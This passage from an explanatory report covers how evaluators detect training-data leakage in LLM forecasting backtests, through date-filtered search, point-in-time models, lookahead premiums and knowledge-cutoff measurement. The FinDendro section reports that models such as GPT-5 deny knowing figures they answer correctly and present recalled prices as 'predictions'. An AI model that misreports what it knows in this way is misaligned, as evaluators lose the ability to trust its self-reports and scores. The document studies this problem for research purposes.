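The drawback is that the collection may be missing the crucial page. Liptay and colleagues ran one agent eight times on 200 hard questions, and on 89 of them its forecast was on the wrong side of 50% every time. They couldn't tell whether the collection lacked the evidence, the question was too hard or the outcome was a real surprise.

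Later events can affect the ranking of pages even when the pages themselves are frozen. The search tool for both editions ranks pages by a live Google search and drops those outside the collection, so pages that later events made prominent can still rise to the top. Wang and colleagues avoid this by ranking their own archive of about 20 million news pages with a keyword formula whose statistics come only from text before the as-of date. They also add live web pages, which a language model first screens for later information without seeing the question. The screener withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful check of 3,087 of its decisions found only 14 pages with later information that had wrongly got through.

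### OracleProto's rules and what they changed

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, combine rules for the weights with rules for the search results. Each question has a resolution date, and the last day from which a model may see material is the day before. A question counts for a model only if

training cutoff ≤ last permitted day < resolution date.

When the model searches, the test software adds the date limit, and the model can't change it. A second language model, which isn't given the question or the answer, then reads each result and drops any that mentions an event after the limit or that it is unsure about.

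Ma and colleagues measured the effect of the second filter on 300 multiple-choice and yes/no questions that resolved between March and September 2026. Four models answered under three conditions, two of which used search and drew on the same saved results. Scores range from 0 to 100, and random guessing would score about 34.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
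|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the content filter raised the scores by 13 to 16 points. In the main test, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model set-ups from the worst, so a difference in filtering could easily outweigh a difference between models. Not all of the increase was leakage, though, because the filter kept only 40–43% of the results and also dropped schedules and forecasts that a person could have read at the time.

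In a sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still stated facts from after the limit. Each attempt at a question drew on seven or eight filtered results, so if the leaks were spread evenly, about one attempt in ten would include at least one leak.

A date rule can also fail when the official resolution date is later than the first reports of the outcome. OracleProto's question about the top three in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix had a resolution date of June 8, so the model could read anything up to June 7. A race report from June 7 named all three drivers. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and got the answer right in all three attempts, while another version didn't search and got it wrong every time.

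### Forecasting events that are still open

Testers can also use only questions that resolve after the training cutoff, provided the stated cutoff is accurate. Wang and colleagues posed all 287 of their questions as of July 1, 2026, a date they put after every model's pretraining cutoff. Because most of the models were released after that date, they also checked how the models scored without search. The best of these scores was equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

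Wang and colleagues conclude that no model appeared to have had access to the outcomes. If the models' scores would have been no worse than 0.25 without leakage, then leakage improved their average by at most about 0.05. That limit is fairly loose, since search improved the best of those models by only about 0.02.

Live forecasting avoids the need for such checks because the model answers before anyone knows the outcome. ForecastBench, the source of the questions in Zhang and Stadie's five-model test, is a live benchmark that combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes two other live benchmarks, Prophet Arena and FutureX, the second of which tests agents that can use tools.

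Results on live forecasts have changed quickly. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, found that the best models did worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. By October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in its sample, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute, which runs the benchmark, projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

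AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which often depend on one-off events and so require more judgement.

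"Indistinguishable" here means that a test of equal accuracy gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.41, too high to rule out equality. A modest gap in either direction would also fit the data. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute compares them with newer models using a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

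A separate comparison on Metaculus uses humans and models from the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not significant (p = 0.935), down from a lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. The two comparisons use different questions and different humans, so their agreement makes rough parity more believable than either would alone.

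A model tested on live questions can't have remembered the outcomes, because they hadn't happened yet, but it may not have worked out its forecasts independently. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model with access to a prediction market can match the human crowd by copying the price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none had clearly beaten the market price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median hadn't beaten it either. Cassi's result on the market questions may therefore depend heavily on market prices.

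A good score on live forecasts doesn't show that the same model's backtests are free of leakage, because the model could forecast next year's elections well and still have memorized the results of the last ones.

### Delay, small samples and expiry

A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days. A preliminary ranking is available after about ten days, but only for questions from databases. Questions for comparing models with people are especially scarce. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) noted that the Metaculus series then offered only 48.

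Even a large set of questions may contain less information than its size suggests, because one event can decide many answers. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 facing questions about US politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would allow for either candidate winning the presidency, but one that assumed the right winner would do better on many of the questions. When many models are compared, the top scorer may just have made the lucky assumption.

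A standard formula shows the cost. If the scores on any two of n questions have correlation ρ, the set is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 500 questions and a correlation of just 0.02, that comes to 46. The earlier calculation that 500 questions would almost never miss a ten-point gap in accuracy assumed independence. With 46, the test would miss such a gap more than half the time. Adding similar questions barely helps, since at this correlation the total can never exceed 50. Paleka and colleagues instead recommend several separate test periods, each with its own as-of date, so that no single election affects them all.

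When many questions come from one source, they are also likely to overlap. In the ForecastBench question bank that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates.

Questions also stop being a clean test when new models have later training cutoffs. Wildman and colleagues built the first Bench to the Future in 2025, and by April 2026 most leading models had later cutoffs. The second edition used questions from October 2025, but Liptay and colleagues found that answers from Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, appeared to draw on information that nobody had in October. FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, has since built a third edition with more than 1,900 questions.

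Wang and colleagues can generate a new set of questions for any past date that their news archive covers, so they don't have to plan the collection in advance. But scores on different sets aren't directly comparable, because one set may be harder than another. To tell whether a new model is better than older ones, the tester has to run the older models on the new questions too, while developers still offer those models.

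## What do models trained only on earlier text show?

Date filters, frozen web pages and the removal of names all control what a language model reads during a test, but they don't change its weights. Developers train a *point-in-time model* only on text from before a fixed date, so in principle it can't have learned about anything later. If it still forecasts well, some of the forecasting must be possible without leakage.

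### One checkpoint per year

The developer starts with a collection of dated documents, removes those dated after the chosen cutoff and trains a model on the rest. A single model soon goes out of date, so most projects produce several *checkpoints* (saved copies of the weights), usually one for each year-end.

In a backtest, each document goes to the latest checkpoint whose training data ended before the document appeared. Arunkumar and colleagues sent every Federal Reserve document from 2021 to a checkpoint whose data ended on 31 December 2020. This rule is conservative, because by December 2021 that checkpoint lacks nearly a year of knowledge that an analyst at the time would have had.

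Some developers train a new model from scratch for each year and give every model the same amount of text. Others train one model on text in date order and save a copy at the end of each year. The second method needs only one training run, but the later copies have been trained on more text, so they may do better for reasons unrelated to leakage.

### From StoriesLM to larger models

The first model families were small. StoriesLM, which Sarkar released in 2024, has 110 million parameters (adjustable weights) and yearly cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. Each checkpoint is the previous one trained on another year of newspapers. Time Machine GPT, also from 2024, is a set of twelve models trained from scratch. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of historical Polish, reports that Time Machine GPT's training text combined news with reconstructed Wikipedia revisions. Wikipedia keeps old versions of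 its articles, so developers can use an article as it stood at the cutoff.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoBERT, which turns text into numbers for use in other models, and ChronoGPT, which can also write text. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on a trillion tokens (word pieces) in date order.

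The largest models trained only on earlier text are historical. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TypewriterLM. Each has a single early cutoff, so neither is much use for replaying modern markets year by year.

| Family | Largest model | Cutoffs | Training text |
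|---|---|---|---|
| StoriesLM | 110 million parameters | 1900–1963 | Newspapers |
| Time Machine GPT | GPT-2 small size | 2011–2022 | Wikipedia revisions, news |
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | 1999–2024 | Web pages, news, scientific papers |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | Web pages, 100 billion tokens per model |
| Kelly and colleagues | 4 billion | 2013–2024 | Web pages, 1 trillion tokens in all |
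| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | Mostly books, 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | Books, newspapers, patents and more, 260 billion tokens |

Kelly and colleagues' model, which was trained only on earlier text, averaged 58.1% on seven common-sense tests, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 of the same size and 58.5% for a Gemma a quarter as large. They nevertheless write that avoiding later text reduces performance "very little". On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, Yan and colleagues measured 23.1% for the version of Kelly and colleagues' model tuned to follow instructions and 23.7% for their own 2024 DatedGPT model. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, though ordinary models of DatedGPT's size hardly did better.

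### Predicting returns without later text

Researchers mostly test whether these models can predict stock returns from news. They usually report a *Sharpe ratio*, the average return of a trading strategy divided by its volatility.

In a March 2025 draft, He and colleagues used each firm's news from one trading day to predict its return on the next. A trading strategy based on these predictions had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80 with ChronoBERT and 4.48 with ChronoGPT, compared with 4.90 for Llama 3.1 8B. ChronoGPT then had only 124 million parameters, while Llama had about 65 times as many. The gap between ChronoGPT and Llama was statistically significant (p = 0.027) but small, so most of the predictability in this test doesn't seem to require hindsight.

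The gap was wider when the models were prompted to judge headlines. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) report a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for ChronoGPT-Instruct and up to 1.76 for ordinary models. They conclude that at least 54% of the predictability (0.95/1.76) persists without leakage, and they accept that the rest reflects both leakage and differences in ability. The 54% is best read as describing the task. It doesn't show that 54% of the ordinary model's own performance was free of leakage, because that model could have used recall on headlines that ChronoGPT-Instruct judged from the text.

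*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) used the 1999 version of ChronoGPT throughout because its training text ends before the test sample begins. The model still predicted returns, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.38 in the first month, against comparison figures of 1.79 and 3.62. Some of that shortfall could be because the news covered products and companies that were not in the model's training text.

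Ratios from different studies aren't comparable. Versions of ChronoGPT have scored from 0.18 to 4.48, depending on the news, the holding period and how researchers turned text into trades.

### The 26.4-basis-point premium

DatedGPT allows a more direct test of leakage because its models share a design and differ mainly in their training cutoffs. Yan and colleagues took 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, at most one per firm per day, and asked the models whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. They scored the answers +1, −1 and 0, and used the scores to predict the next day's return.

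They did this twice. In the clean run, they gave each year's headlines to the model from the previous year. In the other run, they gave all the headlines to the 2024 model. They repeated both runs with the ChronoGPT family and with Kelly and colleagues' models. Each effect below is the number of basis points (hundredths of a percent) by which the predicted return rises when the score rises by one standard deviation.

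| Model | Effect, clean | Effect, 2024 model | Sharpe, clean | Sharpe, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT-instruct | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Kelly and colleagues, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| Kelly and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

The headline result comes from a further regression. If s_clean is the clean model's score and s_late is the 2024 model's, then

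return = β₁ s_clean + β₂ (s_late − s_clean) + firm and date effects + error.

For DatedGPT-instruct, returns were 26.4 basis points higher (t = 10.65) for each one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the two scores. Yan and colleagues call this extra return the lookahead premium. It was 40.1 basis points for Kelly and colleagues' base model and was not statistically significant for ChronoGPT.

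The premium of 26.4 applies to the disagreements between the two models. It is not the amount that leakage added to the model's predictive effect, which rose by only 4.7 basis points, from 28.3 to 33.0.

A positive premium also doesn't require leakage. Rearranging the regression gives

return = (β₁ − β₂) s_clean + β₂ s_late + firm and date effects + error,

so β₂ is just the weight on the 2024 model's score once the clean score is included. Suppose two equally good analysts read the same headlines and make different mistakes. Averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes, so the second analyst gets a positive weight without knowing anything about the future. A useful control would replace the 2024 model with a second clean one, say from two years before the headline, and check how much of the premium remains. Yan and colleagues don't report one.

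The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is better evidence of leakage, although the paper doesn't report whether it is statistically significant. The 2024 model is also slightly more capable, averaging 41.8 on general tests against 39.4 for the 2013 model, which could explain part of the rise. The paper argues that better training data is an unlikely explanation because the clean versions of Kelly and colleagues' model performed steadily after 2014.

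Kelly and colleagues found no such advantage in their test, which ran from January 2014 to May 2020. They turned news into numerical summaries, averaged these by month and built portfolios from them. One version used the previous year's checkpoint, and the other used the final checkpoint throughout. The portfolio from the clean instruction-tuned model earned 11.3% a year more than its exposure to the final model's portfolio would explain. The final model's portfolio earned 4.5% a year more than its exposure to the clean model's portfolio would explain, but this result was only weakly significant.

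Later text helped the same family of models in one test and not in the other. The tests differ in period, holding time and method, any of which could contribute to the different results. Kelly and colleagues suggest that later text changes a model's summaries without necessarily making them better at predicting returns, because the model is trained to predict words. A leakage estimate from one trading task therefore can't simply be applied to another.

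### How later text still gets in

A point-in-time model can still contain later information if the dates on its training text are unreliable. Yan and colleagues filter pages by the date a crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't mention anything from 2016. Publication dates are riskier because pages can change afterwards. He and colleagues rely on publication dates and acknowledge that some may be wrong, for example in digitised print.

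The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* describes how new prefaces, added footnotes and wrong catalogue dates bring later text into collections of old books. Luo and colleagues point out that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", and that talkie can name the US president of 1936 despite its 1930 cutoff. They removed library stamps and catalogue numbers from their own collection and built a new vocabulary of word pieces, since a modern one reflects modern text.

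Later information can also leak in when developers train a model to follow instructions, because newer models wrote many of the available examples. To prevent this, He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 screen examples for anything that emerged or became important after 1999, and kept only those it passed with full confidence. Kelly and colleagues used a looser filter, which removes facts that could become outdated. Its prompt lists a statement about a feature of React 18, a programming tool from 2022, as safe to keep because it will stay true. The filter could therefore let a model with a 2013 cutoff learn about React 18.

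Yan et al. and Luo et al. use a stricter rule, under which an answer may contain only words from a dated source document, plus a short list of function words. A program discards answers that break the rule. But newer models still help to choose the documents or write the questions, which could bias the data towards subjects that became important later.

Hindsight also shapes the model's design. Nobody in 2013 had the transformer, the architecture behind all the recent families, and developers choose training settings that do well on today's benchmarks. These choices don't put later facts into the weights, but they mean that even a backtest with no leaked facts can't show what an investor could have earned at the time. Hindsight in the rest of the system can be more damaging. Arunkumar and colleagues also scored Federal Reserve documents with a simple list of phrases, and they warn that the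 people who compiled the list knew the Fed's later language. For their main forecasting system, they chose the specification using only data from before the test period.

Researchers have mostly tested whether the finished model knows later facts, not how those facts got into it. He and colleagues gave each yearly version of ChronoGPT-Instruct a list of three successive US presidents and asked for the next. None of the 73 answers about elections after a model's cutoff was right. This is evidence against large leaks, but the test could have missed small ones, because the models also got 16 of the 83 earlier elections wrong. A model that can't reliably name Barack Obama as the winner in 2008 might also fail to name a later winner who appeared in only a few misdated pages of its training text.

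In an earlier poster on DatedGPT, Yan and Tang tracked the probability that each yearly model assigned to "Joe Biden" as the winner of the 2020 election. The 2020 model assigned it 38%. The later DatedGPT paper shows that company headlines become steadily less predictable to a model after its cutoff, and Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern for historical events. These checks would miss a small leak. None of these papers measures how much misdated pages, instruction data or design choices add to a forecasting score.

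### What a small clean model shows about a large one

The main objection to this approach is that a clean small model shows only that some forecasting is possible without leakage. It doesn't show that a particular frontier model reasoned. The difference between their scores has two parts:

large model's score − clean model's score = leakage in the large model + difference in honest ability

As with before-and-after comparisons, the scores alone can't separate leakage from ability. The gap between 1.76 and 0.95 in the headline test could come from either or both. Llama could also have reached its 4.90 partly by recall, even though ChronoBERT scored a similar 4.80.

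Comparing yearly versions of one model family removes most of the difference in ability. The versions are close to what Lopez-Lira and colleagues call twins, which are models with the same design trained on different amounts of later text. But these versions are small, and Arunkumar and colleagues note from earlier research that memorisation grows with model size. A premium measured at 1.3 billion parameters may therefore be much too low for a frontier model.

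The objection is right about what a clean model's score can prove on its own, but the model can still serve as a reference if it answers the same questions as the large one. Its score shows how well a forecaster can do on those questions using general expectations and the supplied evidence, which is a better baseline than blind guessing.

How much this helps depends on the question. A frontier model should beat a small clean one at interpreting a complicated earnings report, even without recall. But when the prompt contains only a date, there is almost nothing to interpret, so a large advantage over the clean model points much more clearly to memory. Arunkumar and colleagues use ChronoGPT as a baseline for these date-only prompts.

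## How can evaluators find where a model's knowledge ends?

The makers of point-in-time models choose the training cutoff themselves. For other models, evaluators mostly rely on the cutoff date the developer publishes. OracleProto, for example, uses that date to decide which questions to include, although Ma and colleagues call it an "operational proxy" and accept that a model may know about later events.

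At least three dates could mark the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge. Anthropic lists July 2025 as the end of its training data. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, uses February 2025, which Anthropic gives as the end of the model's general and reliable knowledge. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) asked models which way the market had moved after a given month, and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely stopped answering for months after October 2024. These dates can all be right, because a model may have too little text from the last few months of its training data to answer questions about those months.

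### Why one date is not enough

Training text comes from many sources that end at different times. A developer might combine a web crawl from June with a copy of Wikipedia from March and a set of scientific papers from the year before. New crawls also contain many old pages, so text collected in 2023 can mostly describe the world of 2019.

Coverage of an event also builds up after it happens. A bankruptcy in the last week before the cutoff may appear in a few dozen articles, while one from two years earlier also appears in court reports, books and encyclopedia entries. A model's knowledge should therefore thin out before its training text ends. Jia's measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. Of the seven models with both a measured boundary and a published date, five had boundaries three to eight months before that date, one had a boundary that matched it, and one had a boundary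 a month after it.

Later training stages can also make it harder to find where a model's knowledge ends. The examples developers use to turn a model into an assistant can be newer than the main body of training text. They can also teach the model to decline questions about recent events, which hides knowledge without removing it.

Someone running a backtest needs to know when even traces of a model's knowledge end, which may be many months after that knowledge stops being dependable. Most of the available methods find the earlier point, which is what someone who wants tax advice from the model needs, but a backtest that starts there can still contain leakage.

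### Dating a source by its wording

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an *effective cutoff* for each source, the date of the version that a model fits best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For the opening of each version they measured the model's *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

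Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. If the training data contained many copies of an article as it stood in March 2020, that version should have a lower perplexity than the 2017 or 2022 version. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexities for each month, after dropping the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

The method worked on three model families whose training data can be checked. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were all trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes Wikipedia as of March 2020 and gives it triple weight. All three had their lowest perplexity for that month.

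The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from web crawls, and the deduplication software had missed copies with small differences, such as in the citation numbers. FalconRW had an effective cutoff of about January 2020 for Wikipedia, even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site. Its Wikipedia text came from copies on other websites.

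An evaluator who took the RedPajama date of mid-2019 as the end of the model's knowledge would treat the outcomes of 2021 as unseen in a backtest, even though the training data included articles from 2023 that describe them. Perplexity is lowest for the version with the most copies, which may not be the latest.

Cheng and colleagues' other test is closer to what a backtest needs. It measures perplexity on 500 New York Times articles from each month, and these articles mostly don't change after publication. For the Pile models, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the crawls in their training data ended. Both tests require the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

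### Asking about the news

Evaluators can instead ask a model about dated events, a method that needs only the model's answers. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept the 1,713 that they judged impossible to answer before the news broke. One is about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. They rejected questions about scheduled events, such as one about the date of a state funeral.

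Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. The researchers put the grades in date order and ran an algorithm to find sudden drops. It divides the series into segments so that the grades in each stay close to their average, and adds a penalty for every extra segment so that random noise doesn't produce dozens of breaks. They also tracked refusals, since a model that declines to answer gets the same grade as one that doesn't know.

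xAI's Grok-4 had an average grade of 1.67 until its stated cutoff of November 2024, and then its grades fell in two steps. When asked for its own cutoff, it answered November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its grades dropped in September 2023, and it gave its own cutoff as September 2021.

Claude Sonnet 4 had two breaks. Its average grade was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues tentatively suggest that such partial cutoffs reflect separate stages of training, but their own results cast doubt on this. Of the 35 models they tested, 11 had their first break between 19 and 26 February 2023, and these came from nine developers. It is unlikely that all nine ended a training stage in the same week. Harder questions after that date, or a change in the news text available to everyone, would better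 explain the shared timing.

The later break is more useful for setting up a backtest, but it marks a fall in the average. The model may still have knowledge of some events after it, especially those that received far more coverage than the typical event in the question set.

### FinDendro: what models know and what they claim to know

The news questions go back only to 2021 and cover few of the figures that financial backtests use. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the FinDendro benchmark from 2,226 US facts dated between January 1999 and September 2026. The facts are 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The correct answer is always the value published at the time, before any revision.

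Each fact produces four multiple-choice prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, the choices are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and the prompts are:

1. What was the value?
2. Recall the value from memory. Each choice appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess.
3. Predict the value. Each choice again appears twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction.
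4. Assume that today is May 31, 2023, and predict the value. The choices are the same as in the third prompt.

A model could do well on such questions without remembering anything. Economic figures often barely change from month to month, and repeating the previous month's value would give the right choice for 47% of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues left those facts out when they measured knowledge. The Fed left rates unchanged in 78% of the months, so for its decisions they averaged the accuracies for rises, cuts and unchanged months. Always answering "unchanged" then scores only a third. With these controls, 1,340 facts remain and the chance level is about 0.27.

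| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 |

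GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the controlled facts but marked only 38% of the full set as known. The two percentages cover different sets of facts, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much the model under-reports its knowledge. Its self-reports are still somewhat informative, because it was right far more often on facts it marked as known than on the others.

GPT-5's denials are much less useful. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, and this figure understates the problem for a backtest because it includes facts from after the model's knowledge ended. GPT-5 denied knowing essentially all of those later facts and got 33% of them right. Among the earlier facts it denied knowing, it got 75% right. A test limited to questions whose answers GPT-5 denied knowing would therefore still be badly contaminated.

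A model with a vague memory of a share price could honestly choose "I do not know" and still guess well, because picking 55.51 from four options is easier than producing the figure unaided. Whether it could produce the figure hardly matters for a backtest, since even weak recall can improve a score a lot. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was small for Fed decisions and widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer 5% of the time.

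Giving the model an as-of date changed what it claimed to know but hardly affected its answers. Between the third and fourth prompts, the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. It chose the correct closing price for Intel in January 2021 both as a "guess" and as a "prediction" made the month before, and a backtest would count that prediction as skill.

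### How far to trust the measured boundary

Qian and colleagues place the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above

chance + ½ × (accuracy in 2015–2020 − chance).

If a model got 67% right in 2015–2020, the threshold would be 27% + 20% = 47%. A quarter with 45% accuracy would count as beyond the boundary, even though 45% is well above chance. GPT-5's 33% on the 231 facts after its boundary is also above chance, by about two standard errors if the facts are independent. The model may have seen traces of later text, or it may have extrapolated trends, since the controls remove only the simplest kind of extrapolation.

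Llama 3.3 had the largest mismatch between knowledge and claims. Its accuracy fell to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming to know values until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. The gap stayed at six or seven quarters when the researchers changed the threshold from a half to a third. For GPT-4o, the same change widened the gap from one quarter to six, so the length of these gaps depends quite heavily on the threshold.

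The way the facts were sampled may also partly explain Llama's early boundary. Fed decisions make up a quarter of the facts from before 2021 but only 6% of those from 2021 onwards. If Llama was better at Fed decisions than at prices and economic figures, this change in mix alone would have lowered its score in 2021.

The boundary doesn't apply to all of Llama's knowledge. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, the same model averaged 1.41 out of 2 on news questions up to February 2023, and its last break came in September 2023. So it may not recall the inflation figure for June 2022, but it has probably learned that inflation was high that year. Qian and colleagues point out that the stated cutoff of December 2023 rules out ten quarters after the measured boundary. Backtesting on those quarters would be risky, because the model could use what it learned about the general course of events even without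 the exact figures.

Evaluators can validate the procedure by running it on models with known cutoffs. Qian and colleagues tried this with 11 point-in-time checkpoints, but these small models scored 25–29% both before and after their cutoffs. The models couldn't recall the figures even from their own training periods, so there was no boundary to find.

### Counting the text itself

If the training data is public, evaluators can search it for the documents. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for OLMo-2, an open model with a searchable index of the text from its first training stage. The Federal Reserve reuses whole sentences, so from each statement or set of minutes they took up to three 14-word passages that no earlier Fed document contained. They then counted how often each passage appeared in the index.

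The training text contained 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none of those from 2023 or later. The last match was the statement of 2 November 2022, although the model card gives a cutoff of December 2023. For this source, the training text therefore ends about a year before the stated cutoff.

Coverage was uneven even before that. The search found 183 of the 189 statements released up to 2022 but only 69 of the 183 sets of minutes. A model's exposure would therefore be quite different for a test built on statements than for one built on minutes, even over the same dates.

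Counting matches in the training data is more direct than questioning the model, but it measures only exposure to particular wording. The count would include a newspaper article that quoted a statement but miss a reworded copy. The index also covers only the first training stage. OLMo-2 could have learned about the 2023 rate rises from later stages or from news reports that quote none of the passages, so November 2022 is not a safe starting date for a backtest of Fed policy.

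Outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets and other sources, including text generated by other models. Models with downloadable weights have the same problem if the developer keeps the training data private. Arunkumar and colleagues found no documented cutoff for the Qwen2.5 and Mistral models in their study and had to use the release dates as upper limits. Membership inference, which guesses from token probabilities whether a text was in the training data, is a possible substitute, but in their tests it mostly detected a document's period and type.

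### Choosing a test period

An evaluator should first measure where the model's knowledge ends in the domain of the backtest. For inflation forecasts, this means asking multiple-choice questions about past inflation figures, from several years before the stated cutoff to as recently as possible. The evaluator should leave out months when the figure barely changed, and judge the model by its accuracy rather than by what it claims to know. A second set of questions about economic news can catch a model that can't recall the figures but can recall the events.

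The boundary test needs to use the same settings as the backtest, except that search must be off. Jia warns that several recent models have search or other tools on by default. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved one model's boundary by four months. The test costs little compared with a full backtest. Jia's complete audit, which measures more than the boundary, cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model.

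The backtest should then start after the latest of the measured boundaries and the stated training-data cutoff, rather than after the earlier date for reliable knowledge. For Llama 3.3, the measured boundaries are mid-2021 for financial figures and September 2023 for news, and the developer's stated cutoff is December 2023, so the backtest should start after December 2023. On a strict reading of the as-of date, the first forecast date, not just the first resolution date, must fall after that cutoff.

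A safety gap allows for error in all these dates. Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months, which is a reasonable minimum, but the gap should be at least as wide as the uncertainty in the estimate. *FinCutBench* calls a boundary "tight" when the middle 90% of its date estimates span no more than six months. Some models had much wider ranges, and some showed no decline over the period tested. Jia varied the threshold for recall and found that the boundary moved by at most a month for nine of 12 models, but by as much as nine months for one. If the questions show no clear boundary, the release date is a safer starting point, though a developer can update a model behind an online service after its release.

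Each model needs its own start date for test questions. The boundaries Jia measured ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. In one test, models had to date economic snapshots whose dates had been removed. One model gave the right year for 11 of 16 snapshots from a period that was supposed to come after its training, but more than half of that period came before its measured boundary. For the months after the boundary, it got three of eight right. When several models answer the same questions, the start date should be based on the model with the latest boundary.

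Finally, the evaluator should repeat the backtest with later start dates. With a three-month gap, a test of Llama 3.3 would start in April 2024, and the repeats could start in July and October. If Llama beats a simple inflation forecast by a similar margin each time, the result probably doesn't depend on placing the boundary exactly right. If the advantage disappears as the gap widens, the training data may include text from after the first start date, but it could also be that the model's knowledge is more out of date or that the later months are harder to forecast. Each three-month delay also removes three outcomes from a monthly inflation series, so an advantage can stop being statistically significant without getting smaller.

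## How can evaluators tell whether a model knows a particular outcome?

A measured boundary describes what a model knows on average, so it doesn't show whether the model remembers a particular inflation figure or one day's share price. The most direct check is to name the series and date and ask for the value without supplying any evidence.

### Asking for the number

Lopez-Lira and colleagues ran this check on a fixed version of GPT-4o whose training data ends in October 2023. In each prompt, they asked for an exact value and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Most of the tests covered January 1990 to September 2023, and a smaller set covered the months after that.

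| Series | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after | Answers after |
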